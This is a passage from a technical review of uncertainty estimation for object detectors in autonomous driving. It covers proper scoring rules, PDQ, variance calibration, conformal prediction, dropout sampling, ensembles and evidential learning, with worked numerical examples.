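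Harakeh and Waslander (2021), in *Estimating and Evaluating Regression Predictive Uncertainty in Deep Object Detectors*, found that training with the negative log-likelihood can make a network predict needlessly wide distributions. They added variance heads to DETR, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN and trained each with several losses. DETR and RetinaNet predicted wider distributions with the log-likelihood than with an alternative loss, regardless of the actual error, but Faster R-CNN did not.

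They traced the difference to the boxes each detector learns from. Faster R-CNN learns box positions mostly from candidates that already overlap an object well, whereas DETR and RetinaNet also learn from poor candidates with large errors. The loss penalizes a σ that is too small far more than one that is too large, as the 4-pixel example shows, so training on large errors raises the predicted variances.

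Their alternative is the energy score. Let Z and Z′ be two random boxes drawn from the predicted distribution, and z the true box:

energy score = average distance(Z, z) − ½ × average distance(Z, Z′)

The first term of the energy score is small when the draws land near the true box. Alone, it would favour zero variance around the mean, so the second term rewards spread. For a single edge with a 4-pixel error, the score is 3.44 at a σ of 1, 2.41 at 4 and 4.14 at 16. Unlike the log-likelihood, it penalises the overly wide distribution more than the overly narrow one. During training, Harakeh and Waslander estimated the score from 1,000 random draws per object, which added very little computation.

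The table compares the two losses on COCO. Regression calibration error measures how much the share of true values that fall inside the predicted ranges differs from the expected share.

| Detector | AP, log-likelihood | AP, energy score | Calibration error, log-likelihood | Calibration error, energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 37.1 | 40.0 | 0.051 | 0.007 |
| RetinaNet | 35.1 | 36.0 | 0.024 | 0.006 |
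| Faster R-CNN | 37.1 | 37.3 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The wide distributions did help with badly placed boxes. For boxes with an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5, the DETR trained with the log-likelihood had slightly better energy scores than the one trained with the energy score itself. Harakeh and Waslander still prefer the energy score because correct boxes outnumber badly placed ones by at least two to one. That argument is weaker for a vehicle, because badly placed boxes may be the dangerous ones.

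Both losses are proper scoring rules, meaning that no prediction has a better expected score than the true distribution. A detector therefore cannot improve its expected score by predicting too much or too little uncertainty. AP is not proper, since it ignores the variance. Direct moment matching, a loss that pulls the predicted variance towards the squared error of each box, is not proper either. If a box happens to be exactly right, this loss is lowest when the predicted variance is zero, however uncertain the edges were.

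Harakeh and Waslander recommend evaluating with both proper scoring rules, log-likelihood and the energy score, because each can miss poor uncertainty estimates. Some networks kept a steady log-likelihood just by predicting wide distributions everywhere. Networks trained with moment matching predicted very narrow distributions. Their energy scores were similar to those of the other networks, but their log-likelihood was much worse.

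They also found a fault that neither loss removed. In RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, the predicted spread shrank as boxes improved, but only for IoUs between about 0.5 and 0.9, the range that supplies most of their training examples. Below 0.5 the relation reversed, so the worst boxes had narrower distributions than mediocre ones. DETR learns from boxes of every quality, and its predicted spread shrank steadily as the error fell.

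### Probability-based detection quality

Proper scoring rules evaluate one matched box at a time. *Probabilistic Object Detection* (Hall et al., 2018) introduced probability-based detection quality (PDQ), which evaluates a detector's whole output, including false positives and missed objects.

PDQ uses the predicted corner distributions to compute the probability that each pixel belongs to the object. A conventional box gives every pixel inside it a probability of 1 and every pixel outside it 0, while the probabilities for a box with uncertain corners decrease gradually near the edges. The spatial quality compares these probabilities with the object's true outline. It reaches its maximum of 1 when every pixel of the object has a probability of 1 and every background pixel has 0, as *Stochastic-YOLO* (2020) explains. The label quality is the probability that the detector gives to the object's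 true class.

The quality of a matched pair is the geometric mean of the two, and PDQ is

PDQ = Σ √(spatial quality × label quality) / (N_TP + N_FP + N_FN)

where the sum runs over the matched pairs. A box with a spatial quality of 0.64 and a label quality of 0.81 has a pair quality of 0.72. If a detector has three such boxes, one false positive and one missed object, its PDQ is 3 × 0.72 / 5, or 0.43.

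The measure uses an algorithm to choose the best pairing of boxes and objects, so it needs no IoU cut-off. Conventional detectors had fairly high label quality but weak spatial quality, and versions with uncertainty estimates scored markedly better.

*A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020) notes that PDQ applies at a single score threshold, which the user must choose beforehand, and has no straightforward extension to 3D boxes.

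Harakeh and Waslander object that PDQ is not a proper scoring rule. They compared predictions for one true box, all with the same variance. A box 15 pixels too small on every side got a spatial quality of 51.9%, while one 14 pixels too large got 50.0%, even though the larger box was closer to the truth and had a better log-likelihood and energy score. Preferring the smaller box is also wrong for a vehicle steering past a pedestrian, since a box that is too small leaves part of the person outside.

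Contestants in *The Probabilistic Object Detection Challenge* (2019), which ranked entries by PDQ, also found a way to game the measure. *A Mask-RCNN Baseline for Probabilistic Object Detection* (2019), by Ammirato and Berg, was one of two papers that reported higher scores after setting the probability of one class to 1 and the others to 0. PDQ therefore works best as a summary alongside proper scores, and is useful mainly because it counts missed objects.

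### Comparing predicted ranges with actual errors

Checking whether variances have the right size requires counting how often the truth falls inside the predicted range. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, do this in three steps:

1. Divide each error by its predicted standard deviation: r = (true value − mean) / σ.
2. For each nominal coverage p, find how many standard deviations either side of the mean should contain a share p of a Gaussian's values. For 50% it is 0.67, for 90% it is 1.64, and for 95% it is 1.96.
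3. Count the share of boxes for which r is within that limit. This is the observed coverage.

The miscalibration area is the area between the observed and nominal coverage, ∫₀¹ |observed(p) − p| dp, where p is the nominal coverage. If errors are typically twice as large as the network predicts, the observed coverage is 26% at a nominal 50%, 59% at 90% and 67% at 95%, and the miscalibration area is 0.20. A network whose standard deviations are twice too large has the same area, so the curve is needed to tell whether the predicted standard deviations are too small or too large.

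If the predicted variances are all wrong by the same factor, the fault is easy to correct. As with temperature scaling of scores, an engineer can multiply every variance by one number T, fitted on a calibration set. The value of T that minimises the negative log-likelihood is the average of r², where r is the error divided by the predicted standard deviation. If errors are twice as large as predicted, T is 4 and every standard deviation doubles.

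A single scaling factor cannot correct variances that are too large for some boxes and too small for others. Suppose half the boxes are on nearby cars with a typical error of 2 pixels, half are on distant cars with a typical error of 10, and the network predicts a σ of 7.2 for all of them. The average of r², where r is the error divided by σ, is already 1, so rescaling leaves σ unchanged. The 90% range covers 88% of all edges, which is close to the target, but it covers almost every nearby edge and only 76% of the distant ones.

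Isotonic regression is more flexible because it can increase small variances and decrease large ones, but the network must still predict different variances for the two kinds of car. Some versions first divide the errors and variances by the size of the box, so that large objects do not dominate the fit.

All these calculations compare a prediction with a true box, so researchers compute them only on matched boxes, which excludes false positives and missed objects. For false positives, Harakeh and Waslander could report only how wide the distributions were, and they left missed objects out.

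The restriction also distorts the results for matched boxes, because the matching rule removes the largest errors. A box on a car 40 pixels wide falls below an IoU of 0.5 if it is more than about 13 pixels off sideways. If a detector's sideways errors on such cars have a standard deviation of 10 pixels, and it predicts this value correctly, about 18% of the boxes fail to match. The errors of the remaining boxes have a standard deviation of about 7 pixels, so the correct variance looks too large, and recalibrating on them would make it too small.

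### Box variances under dataset shift

Harakeh and Waslander tested their detectors on corrupted COCO images and on photographs of the same classes from another collection, OpenImages. The predicted box distributions got worse under both shifts. For the detectors trained with the energy score, the regression calibration error more than doubled on OpenImages, from 0.005–0.007 to 0.012–0.017.

For DETR and RetinaNet trained with the log-likelihood, the calibration error fell instead, from 0.051 to 0.033 for DETR. This is probably because their predicted distributions were too wide on COCO, and the larger errors on the new photographs came closer to matching that width. The same effect improved the calibration of underconfident classifiers on corrupted images.

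For false positives, the predicted spread was narrowest on ordinary COCO images, wider on the shifted photographs, and widest on images without any COCO object. The variance can therefore indicate that the data has changed, but the calibration errors suggest that it often doesn't grow by the right amount.

As with scores, a fixed temperature cannot adapt to the shift. Beemelmanns and colleagues therefore vary the correction with feature density, which measures how common a box's internal representation is among the training examples. They report that this improves both scores and variances for 3D boxes under shift.

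In *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) use the variance to adjust the width of each range and rely on conformal prediction for its coverage. Conformal prediction widens predicted ranges by a margin chosen so that a set share of true values falls inside them on labelled calibration data. The plain version gives every edge the same margin in pixels. The scaled version uses a multiple of the predicted σ, so a distant or half-hidden car gets a wider margin than a nearby car in clear view.

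Their detector is an EfficientDet, a compact single-stage model, with a variance head trained on the log-likelihood. They trained one copy on KITTI and another on BDD100K, and also ran the second on CODA, a collection of unusual road scenes. Coverage is the share of true boxes that lie entirely inside the widened box, and the IoU compares the widened box with the true one:

| Test data | Coverage, same margin | Coverage, scaled | IoU, same margin | IoU, scaled |
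|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 75% | 72% | 75.0% | 80.4% |
| BDD100K | 74% | 72% | 43.2% | 46.2% |
| CODA | 72% | 70% | 44.8% | 50.6% |

Scaling by the variance gave tighter boxes on all three datasets, with the largest gain on CODA. Coverage fell by two or three points and still met the guarantee only because the guarantee is weak. The researchers allowed a 10% failure rate for each of the four edges, which guarantees just 60% coverage for the whole box. On CODA, nearly three in ten true boxes extended outside the widened box, which is far too many for a collision margin.

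Recalibrating the variances with isotonic regression before the conformal step added little. On KITTI, a single global correction left the IoU at 80.4%. Such a correction matters little because doubling every σ would halve the conformal multiplier, so only the relative sizes of the variances matter.

The CODA result is weaker evidence about shift than it appears. The detector had not trained on CODA, but the researchers fitted the margins on 80% of the CODA predictions and tested on the other 20%. A vehicle in a new city would have no labels from that city for fitting the margins. The result does show that variances learned on BDD100K still separated easy boxes from hard ones on unfamiliar scenes.

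### Calibrating to the spread of human annotators

Every method described so far compares the predicted edge with a single labelled one, as though the label were exact. In *Calibrating Probabilistic Object Detectors with Annotator Disagreement*, Tan, Addison and Li (2026) instead train detectors to match the spread of boxes drawn by several people. Their main dataset has 3,755 dental X-rays, each labelled by five of 28 dentists. The dentists' agreement was 0.109 on a scale where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

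The method first groups boxes that appear to mark the same object. The class target is the share of annotators who chose each class, and an annotator who drew no box counts as a vote for "background". The target variance for an edge is

variance = ((highest position − lowest position) / 2z)²

where z depends on the share of annotators who drew the box. If four of five drew it, z is 1.28, the number of standard deviations either side of the mean that contains 80% of a Gaussian. With left edges between 100 and 110 pixels, the target standard deviation is 3.9 pixels. If all five had drawn the box with edges over the same 10 pixels, it would be only 1.5, because the method caps the share at 99.9% and z rises to 3.29.

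This formula ties doubt about an object's existence to doubt about its position, though Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the two are often unrelated. The formula also fails for the most doubtful objects. If only one annotator of five draws a box, the highest and lowest positions are the same, so the target variance is zero.

Training uses a form of moment matching that pulls the predicted mean and variance towards the annotators' values. Isotonic regression then corrects the class probabilities and the variances on held-out images. The evaluation combines four errors, one of which covers missed objects. That error is the average share of annotators who marked each missed object, so a detector can lower it by also missing objects that few annotators marked. If it misses one object that all five annotators marked, the error is 100%, and if it also misses nine that only one annotator marked,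 the error drops to 28%.

Tan and colleagues tested three detectors on the dental images, on chest X-rays and on everyday photographs with simulated annotators. The method lowered the combined error in all nine combinations of detector and dataset, by 1.8 to 6.8 percentage points compared with detectors trained on the log-likelihood. Deep ensembles of ordinary detectors, each trained on different annotators' labels, did better than the method in six of the nine but took several times as much computation to run.

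The predicted box variances remained poorly calibrated. On the dental images, the share of annotators' boxes that fell inside a predicted range differed from the detector's certainty for that range by 41 to 48 percentage points on average. For RetinaNet, the new training loss alone left this error at about 52 points, while isotonic regression alone reduced it to 43.5. As with confidence scores, most of the improvement came from recalibration rather than the new loss.

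Tan and colleagues did not test the method under dataset shift, and it would be hard to apply to driving data because it needs several independent boxes for each object. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* collected multiple opinions on object classes but left out uncertainty about box positions because the extra annotation would have exceeded its budget.

Predicted variances can also guide people who check labels. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) used a detector with recalibrated variances to show reviewers which box edges were uncertain, and used the average uncertainty in an image as a measure of its difficulty. The study needed more complete reference labels for its KITTI images, and correcting the originals raised the number of boxes from 566 to 955. The objects missing from KITTI's labels are mostly distant or heavily hidden, and their edges are the hardest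 to place. A variance head trained on these labels therefore gets few examples of the boxes for which its estimates matter most.

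## Combining detections from dropout samples and ensembles

A variance head is part of the same network that predicts the box, so when an unfamiliar scene causes errors in the box, the variance estimate may be wrong too. Sampling methods run several versions of a network on the same image and treat disagreement between their outputs as a sign of uncertainty. Classifier outputs can be combined with simple arithmetic, but with a detector the engineer must first decide which boxes from different versions show the same object. Matching errors can distort both the score and the variance.

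### Averaging a classifier's predictions

Dropout is a training technique that silences a random share of a network's units at every step. Engineers normally switch it off once training ends. Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani introduced in 2016, leaves it on. The network processes the same image T times with different units silenced each time, and the method averages the class probabilities:

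p(y | x) ≈ (1/T) Σₜ p(y | x, Wₜ)

Here Wₜ is the set of weights that remain active in pass t. Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026) explain the reasoning behind the formula in *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*. A Bayesian network would average over all possible weights, giving more influence to those the training data make more plausible, but that average is intractable for a deep network. Gal and Ghahramani argued that training with dropout and weight decay approximately fits a simpler distribution to the plausible weights, and that each random pass draws one sample from it.

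Dropout sampling assumes that randomly disabling units resembles actual uncertainty about the weights. How much the passes disagree depends partly on the dropout rate the engineer chooses, and at a rate of zero they all agree. The network also has to learn to work with dropout. When Müller and colleagues added it to pretrained detectors and trained them only briefly afterwards, the detectors tolerated rates of no more than about 1%.

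A deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed in 2017, replaces the random dropout passes with several separately trained networks. They usually share an architecture and a training procedure. According to *Asymmetric Duos* (2025), different random starting weights and a different order of training images are usually enough to make the networks diverse. The method assumes that the networks will agree where the training data determine the answer and differ elsewhere. This assumption fails when they all make the same mistake, as when five networks trained without electric scooters all label a scooter as a bicycle.

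Some ensembles average logits instead of probabilities, which produces a different score. If one network assigns a pedestrian a probability of 0.99 and another assigns 0.50, the average probability is 0.75, but averaging the logits and converting the result back to a probability gives 0.91.

The entropy of the averaged class probabilities q, −Σ q ln q, gives a single uncertainty value. Suppose one pass gives an object probabilities of 0.9 for car and 0.1 for bicycle, and another gives the reverse. Each pass alone has an entropy of 0.33, but their average, 0.5 for each class, has an entropy of 0.69. Disagreement between the passes therefore increases the measured uncertainty.

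### Grouping boxes from different passes

A classifier lists the same classes in the same order on every pass, so entries correspond across passes, but a detector returns a different list of boxes each time, in a different order and often of a different length. *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (Miller, Nicholson and colleagues, 2017), which first applied Monte Carlo dropout to detection, gives an example from one indoor image. A single pass returned 9 boxes, and 42 passes returned 393, which the method sorted into 29 groups.

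Merging the lists involves several choices, beginning with how to measure the similarity of two boxes. Most methods use IoU, and often also require both boxes to have the same most likely class. Another option is to compare the full class probabilities.

The next choice is the clustering rule. The most common one, the basic sequential algorithmic scheme (BSAS), takes the boxes one at a time. A box joins the most similar existing group if the similarity reaches a set threshold, and otherwise starts a new group. The Hungarian method pairs the boxes of each pass with the existing groups so that the total dissimilarity is lowest. Density-based rules such as HDBSCAN group boxes that are densely packed and need no IoU threshold.

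The engineer must then decide whether to allow two boxes from the same pass in one group. Forbidding this makes sense if the boxes show different objects, but not if one is a duplicate of the other. In *GroupEnsemble*, Yang, Popović and colleagues (2026) forbade it in a transformer detector and got slightly worse results, because the excluded duplicates became false positives.

If only one pass detects an object, the variance of its box is zero, so without special treatment the least supported detections would look the most precise. Beemelmanns and colleagues remove such boxes in their sampling baselines for 3D detection. *LiDAR-MIMO* (2022), a paper on detecting objects in lidar scans, requires more than half of the outputs to agree, which discards a pedestrian detected through fog in only two of five passes. Yang and colleagues keep every group but multiply its highest score by the share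 of passes that found the object, so a box scored 0.9 in one pass out of five ends up with 0.18.

Finally, the method combines the n boxes in a group. The simplest version averages their scores and coordinates and computes the covariance matrix C of the coordinates:

b̄ = (1/n) Σᵢ bᵢ

C = (1/n) Σᵢ (bᵢ − b̄)(bᵢ − b̄)ᵀ

Each bᵢ is a column of four numbers, one for each edge. The diagonal of C holds the variance of each edge, and the other entries show whether two edges move together. Yang and colleagues give higher-scoring boxes more weight in both sums. Averaging can fail for the heading of a 3D box, since two boxes on the same car may point in opposite directions and their average would point sideways. *LiDAR-MIMO* takes the heading of the most confident box instead.

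### Two pedestrians merged into one

Suppose two pedestrians walk side by side and their boxes have the same top and bottom edges. Pedestrian A's true left and right edges are at 100 and 140 pixels, and B's are at 110 and 150. The detector makes four passes and finds both people each time. For A it returns the edge pairs (99, 139), (101, 139), (99, 141) and (101, 141), and for B it returns the same pairs shifted right by 10 pixels.

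Any box on A overlaps any box on B with an IoU between 0.54 and 0.67. A clustering threshold of 0.5 therefore puts all eight boxes in one group:

| Group | Mean left edge | Mean right edge | Variance of each edge | Covariance of the two edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 100 | 140 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 110 | 150 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B merged | 105 | 145 | 26 | 25 |

The standard deviation of each edge rises from 1 pixel to 5.1. Because the two edges now vary together, the variance of the width is 26 + 26 − 2 × 25 = 2, the same as for either pedestrian alone. The merged output describes one person of known width and uncertain horizontal position, although the detector had located two people to within about a pixel. If A scored 0.9 in every pass and B scored 0.6, the average score is 0.75, which is right for neither. The merged box has an IoU of 0.78 with each pedestrian, so an evaluation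 would count it as a true positive for one and record the other as missed.

A threshold of 0.7 separates the two people. A threshold of 0.95 is too high, because two of A's boxes have an IoU of only 0.90 and A could be split into several groups. Miller and colleagues still chose 0.95 in their 2017 study, after finding that 0.8 often merged different objects in cluttered scenes. They argued that a later stage can join groups more easily than it can separate them.

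A rule that two boxes from the same pass cannot be joined also solves this example, even at a threshold of 0.5. The rule does not help if two of the passes find only A and the other two find only B, because then no pass contains both.

### Rejecting unknown objects

Miller and colleagues used dropout sampling in 2017 to recognise objects from outside the training classes. They trained the detector SSD with two dropout layers, fine-tuned it on COCO, and tested it on 30,000 rendered images of indoor scenes, in which 100 of the 182 object classes were unknown. The method rejects any group of detections whose averaged class probabilities have entropy above a threshold. Open-set error is the number of accepted detections that give an unknown object a known class.

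The plain detector made 18,331 open-set errors at its best F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), which was 0.220. With ten dropout passes and an entropy threshold that gave the same F1, the number fell to 8,225. More passes did not lower it further, and 42 passes gave 9,256. Sampling also raised recall by 12.3 percentage points at the plain detector's precision of 32.8%.

Part of the reduction in open-set errors does not require sampling, since rejecting high-entropy boxes after a single pass cut the errors to 12,638, with an F1 of 0.227. The gain in recall is less certain because the study counts every group with the right class that overlaps an object as a true positive, and the strict threshold of 0.95 can leave several groups on one object. If three groups cover one chair and the detector misses another, recall is 75% instead of 50%. Duplicates also inflate the open-set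 error, so the fall in errors is more reliable than the gain in recall.

In a second study, Miller, Dayoub and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Merging Strategies for Sampling-based Uncertainty Techniques in Object Detection*, kept the sampling fixed and varied the merging. They trained SSD on the 20 classes of Pascal VOC and made 20 dropout passes per image. The test data were 4,952 VOC images, 918 COCO images without any VOC class, and 2,899 underwater images. Their main measure, uncertainty error, is the average of two shares: correct detections that an entropy threshold rejects, and incorrect detections that it accepts. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows the lowest error that any threshold achieved, in percent:

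| Merging rule | Known classes | Unknown objects, everyday photographs | Unknown objects, underwater | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sampling | 22.7 | 23.5 | 16.2 | 21.6 |
| BSAS, IoU 0.95 | 22.2 | 19.5 | 10.5 | 18.6 |
| BSAS, IoU 0.95, same class | 21.6 | 17.8 | 9.9 | 17.5 |
| BSAS, IoU 0.9, same class, one box per pass | 20.7 | 20.2 | 10.3 | 18.2 |
| Hungarian method, same class | 20.1 | 21.1 | 10.8 | 18.3 |
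| HDBSCAN on box corners | 21.3 | 22.7 | 12.7 | 19.8 |

Requiring grouped detections to have the same class helped most variants. Comparing full class probabilities usually did not help, perhaps because dropout changes the probabilities more than it changes the winning class. Rules that allow only one box from each pass in a group did best on known classes, where other rules sometimes merged neighbouring objects and made correct detections look uncertain.

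Sampling helped less with unknown objects in everyday photographs, which resemble the training images more than underwater scenes do. HDBSCAN lowered the error there by only 0.8 points. This harder test is more relevant to vehicles, whose unknown objects will mostly appear in ordinary street scenes. The errors in the table are also a best case, because the researchers chose the best threshold using the test data, while a deployed system would have to set it in advance.

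Miller and colleagues also compared the spread of each group's boxes with the accuracy of the merged box. With BSAS, accurate boxes reliably had a small spread, so a large spread is a useful warning that a box may be inaccurate. Some inaccurate boxes also had a small spread, so a small spread does not guarantee a good box.

### Fusing duplicates instead of deleting them

In these studies, non-maximum suppression had already deleted most overlapping boxes before the merging began. Harakeh, Smart and Waslander (2019) argue in *BayesOD* that this discards information about uncertainty. Their method, built on RetinaNet, averages the dropout samples for each anchor, one of a fixed grid of starting boxes from which the detector makes its predictions. The anchors stay the same from pass to pass, so the samples need no matching. The variance of an anchor's box is the spread of its positions across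 passes plus the average variance the network predicts for it.

BayesOD then groups anchors that overlap the highest-scoring one and fuses them all. For a single edge, with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ² from anchor i, the fused variance and mean are

σ² = 1 / Σᵢ (1/σᵢ²)

μ = σ² × Σᵢ (μᵢ/σᵢ²)

The mean of BayesOD's fused box resembles the weighted average in variance voting, but BayesOD computes a variance for the box as well. It also pools the class predictions of the whole group instead of keeping only those of the top-scoring anchor.

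Harakeh and colleagues report that BayesOD lowered the uncertainty error based on the box distribution by 9.8 to 13.1% compared with the next best method on COCO, Pascal VOC, BDD100K and KITTI. It also lowered the uncertainty error based on class probabilities by 1.6 to 5.2% and raised PDQ by 0.07 to 3%. Uncertainty error measures how well the estimates separate correct from incorrect detections, so a lower value does not show that the variances have the right size.

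The fused variances may be too small, because the fusion formula assumes that the anchors' errors are independent, while neighbouring anchors use nearly the same pixels. If ten anchors each have a standard deviation of 4 pixels, the fused standard deviation is 1.3 pixels, even if a parked van has shifted all ten boxes 6 pixels to the right. The formula also ignores disagreement between boxes. If eight anchors, four on each of two pedestrians, each have a standard deviation of 1 pixel, the fused box lies midway between the pedestrians with a standard deviation of 0.35 pixels. Plain sampling makes the same mistake but gives it a large variance.

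### What sampling does to calibration

Pathiraja and colleagues found only a small effect on scores when they varied the number of dropout passes per image in their training loss, MCCL, while training FCOS on COCO. D-ECE was 16.57% for the baseline, 16.27% with three passes and 16.19% with ten, while AP at an IoU of 0.5 fell from 52.3 to 51.2. These passes feed the training loss, so the experiment provides little evidence about averaging passes in a deployed detector. In a separate test without the two calibration terms, training on averaged dropout outputs lowered D-ECE from 15.90% to 15.28% on corrupted COCO images but raised it from 12.90% to 13.12% on Sim10k.

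Yang and colleagues provide a more direct comparison. They trained a DETR-type detector on Cityscapes and tested it on clear images and on the densest version of Foggy Cityscapes. They also trained and tested a version on COCO. Dropout and the ensemble each supplied five lists of boxes, which the researchers merged with BSAS at an IoU of 0.7. The table gives D-ECE in percent for boxes scored above 0.3, where lower is better, and PDQ, where higher is better:

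| Test images | D-ECE, one pass | D-ECE, dropout | D-ECE, ensemble | PDQ, one pass | PDQ, dropout | PDQ, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 11.8 | 10.9 | 9.8 | 9.4 | 18.9 | 19.3 |
| Foggy Cityscapes | 17.1 | 14.6 | 12.1 | 9.5 | 17.7 | 17.5 |
| COCO | 11.1 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 9.7 | 17.4 | 19.1 |

Fog raised the single detector's calibration error by 5.3 points and the ensemble's by only 2.3, which agrees with what Ovadia and colleagues found for classifiers. But the ensemble did not recover the objects lost in fog, where its AP was 26.4 and the single detector's was 26.1. Both had an AP of about 38 in clear weather. PDQ roughly doubled with sampling, mainly because the single detector outputs no uncertainty for its boxes, which PDQ penalises.

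The five networks shared one frozen encoder, which extracts features from the image, and differed only in their later layers. If fog corrupts those features, all five networks receive the same corrupted ones, so networks trained separately from start to finish might disagree more. Yang and colleagues did not test this.

The merging rule also affected calibration more than the choice between dropout and an ensemble did. On clear Cityscapes images, Yang and colleagues tested three ways to merge the five lists of detections that their own method obtains from one pass. Averaging the scores gave a D-ECE of 14.1% and taking the highest score gave 13.4%, both worse than the single detector's 11.8%. Multiplying the highest score by the share of lists that contained the object gave 10.4%. The single detector was already underconfident, and averaging lowered its scores further. Averaging might have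 worked better for an overconfident detector.

Scaling also lowers some box scores below 0.3, where D-ECE ignores them, so part of the improvement may come from a change in which boxes are counted. The ensemble's error on COCO was still large at 9.2%, while another transformer detector had 0.9% after Platt scaling. An engineer could fit a calibrator to the merged scores, but this comparison did not include one.

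Müller and colleagues examined whether uncertainty grows when detection fails. They tested three detectors on COCO and on COCO-O, which shows the same classes in bad weather, paintings, cartoons, sketches and tattoos. With dropout and up to 20 passes, AP and the average entropy of the detections were:

| Detector | AP, COCO | AP, weather | AP, tattoos | Entropy, COCO | Entropy, weather | Entropy, tattoos |
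|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 27.0 | 16.8 | 6.4 | 0.796 | 1.101 | 1.569 |
| YOLOv8x | 49.9 | 41.3 | 15.6 | 0.0092 | 0.0101 | 0.0112 |
| RT-DETR | 44.9 | 39.3 | 13.7 | 0.0936 | 0.0942 | 0.1247 |

Entropy nearly doubled for Faster R-CNN on tattoos but rose by only 22% for YOLOv8x, although both lost more than two thirds of their AP. Müller and colleagues take this as a sign that YOLOv8x and RT-DETR are overconfident. The way entropy is calculated for YOLOv8x may explain part of the difference, because it is the average of a separate yes-or-no entropy for each of the 80 classes. If only one class is uncertain, this average can't exceed 1/80, or 0.0125, and it was already 0.0092 for YOLOv8x on ordinary photographs.

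The position of the dropout layers also mattered. On COCO, RT-DETR's average calibration error was 10.9% with dropout in the earlier half of the modified layers and 7.7% with dropout in the later half. Faster R-CNN had lower error with dropout in the earlier half, so the best position may depend on the detector. The study has no single-pass baseline for these results and did not measure calibration error on the shifted images, so it is unclear whether sampling made the scores on those images more trustworthy. In bad weather, RT-DETR's AP fell by an eighth while its entropy rose by less than 1%, too little for a monitor based on entropy alone to detect the drop.

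## Estimating uncertainty in a single pass on vehicle hardware

Dropout sampling and ensembles multiply the work a vehicle's computer does for each frame. A sensor that delivers 10 frames per second leaves 100 milliseconds (ms) between frames, and tracking and planning need part of that time. A detector that takes 30 ms per frame fits comfortably, but five runs in sequence take 150 ms, so the computer would have to skip frames.

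Repeating only the later layers takes less time than repeating the whole network. If feature extraction takes 20 of the 30 ms, one extraction and five passes through the remaining layers take 70 ms. An ensemble of complete networks also needs memory for every copy. A network with 20 million 16-bit weights occupies 40 megabytes, and five occupy 200.

The figure of 30 ms is realistic for embedded hardware. *MQCODet* (2026), a detector that finds pedestrians in paired colour and thermal images from drones, took 32.7 ms per frame on Nvidia's Jetson AGX Xavier embedded computer, with images of 640 by 640 pixels. Five runs would take 164 ms. *Embedded Bi-Temporal Building Damage Assessment for On-Board Data Reduction* (2026) reports 25.6 ms on the Jetson AGX Orin for a network for finding damaged buildings in images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. An added alignment step raised this to 38.8 ms, and moving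 non-maximum suppression off the graphics processor added another 3 to 5 ms. Neither paper timed an uncertainty method, but one that merges boxes from several passes on the main processor would probably incur a similar delay.

Single-pass methods estimate uncertainty from one run of the detector. A variance head, one such method, adds almost no computation but mainly captures noise in the data. The methods below are also meant to detect unfamiliar inputs.

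### Evidence instead of probabilities

An ordinary classifier must distribute a total probability of 1 among its classes, so it gives the same output for an object that looks half like a car and half like a van as for one it knows nothing about. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, trained a network to output an amount of evidence eₖ, zero or more, for each of K classes. The class probabilities p and the uncertainty u follow from the evidence:

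S = Σₖ (eₖ + 1)

pₖ = (eₖ + 1) / S

u = K / S

With three classes, the formulas give:

| Evidence for car, van, truck | S | Probabilities | Uncertainty u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27, 0, 0 | 30 | 0.93, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.1 |
| 9, 9, 9 | 30 | 0.33 each | 0.1 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 0.33 each | 1 |

The last two rows have the same probabilities but different uncertainties. The values eₖ + 1 define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of class probabilities. Large values concentrate the distribution around one set, and with no evidence, every set is equally likely.

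The training loss for one image adds up, over the classes, the squared error of the probability and the variance of the Dirichlet distribution:

loss = Σₖ [(yₖ − pₖ)² + pₖ(1 − pₖ) / (S + 1)]

Here yₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. If the network gives an evidence of 27 for car, the loss is 0.01 when the object is a car and 1.81 when it is a truck. With no evidence for any class, the loss is 0.83. A network that is usually wrong about some kind of image therefore gets a lower loss on those images by giving little or no evidence. An extra penalty pushes evidence for wrong classes towards zero.

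Sensoy and colleagues illustrated the effect by rotating a handwritten 1. An ordinary network classified it with high probability as a 2 at rotations of 60 to 100 degrees and as a 5 at 110 to 130 degrees. The evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply beyond about 50 degrees.

### Evidential regression for boxes

*Deep Evidential Regression* (2019) applies the idea to continuous quantities such as the position of a box edge. The network outputs four numbers, γ, ν, α and β, which describe a distribution over possible means and variances:

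predicted position = γ

aleatoric variance = β / (α − 1)

epistemic variance = β / (ν(α − 1))

The number ν acts like a count of observations behind the predicted position. With γ = 100, ν = 4, α = 3 and β = 32, the predicted edge is at 100 pixels. Noise contributes a standard deviation of 4 pixels, and limited knowledge contributes 2 pixels.

Training combines a likelihood term with a penalty, |error| × (2ν + α), which discourages evidence for inaccurate predictions. The likelihood depends on β and ν only through β(1 + ν)/ν, so it cannot determine how to divide the variance into aleatoric and epistemic parts. For example, β = 32 with ν = 4 and β = 8 with ν = 0.25 both give 40. With α = 3, the two pairs fit the data equally well, but the first gives an aleatoric variance of 16 and an epistemic variance of 4, and the second gives the reverse. The penalty favours the smaller ν, so the division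 depends on the penalty more than on the data. *Deep Evidential Regression* lists tuning the penalty's weight as one of the method's main limitations.

*EvCenterNet* (Nallapareddy, Sirohi and colleagues, 2023) uses both kinds of evidence in a detector. It builds on CenterNet, which marks object centres on a coarse grid and predicts a width and height at each centre. EvCenterNet estimates the evidence for and against a centre of each class at every grid position, and predicts the width and height with evidential regression.

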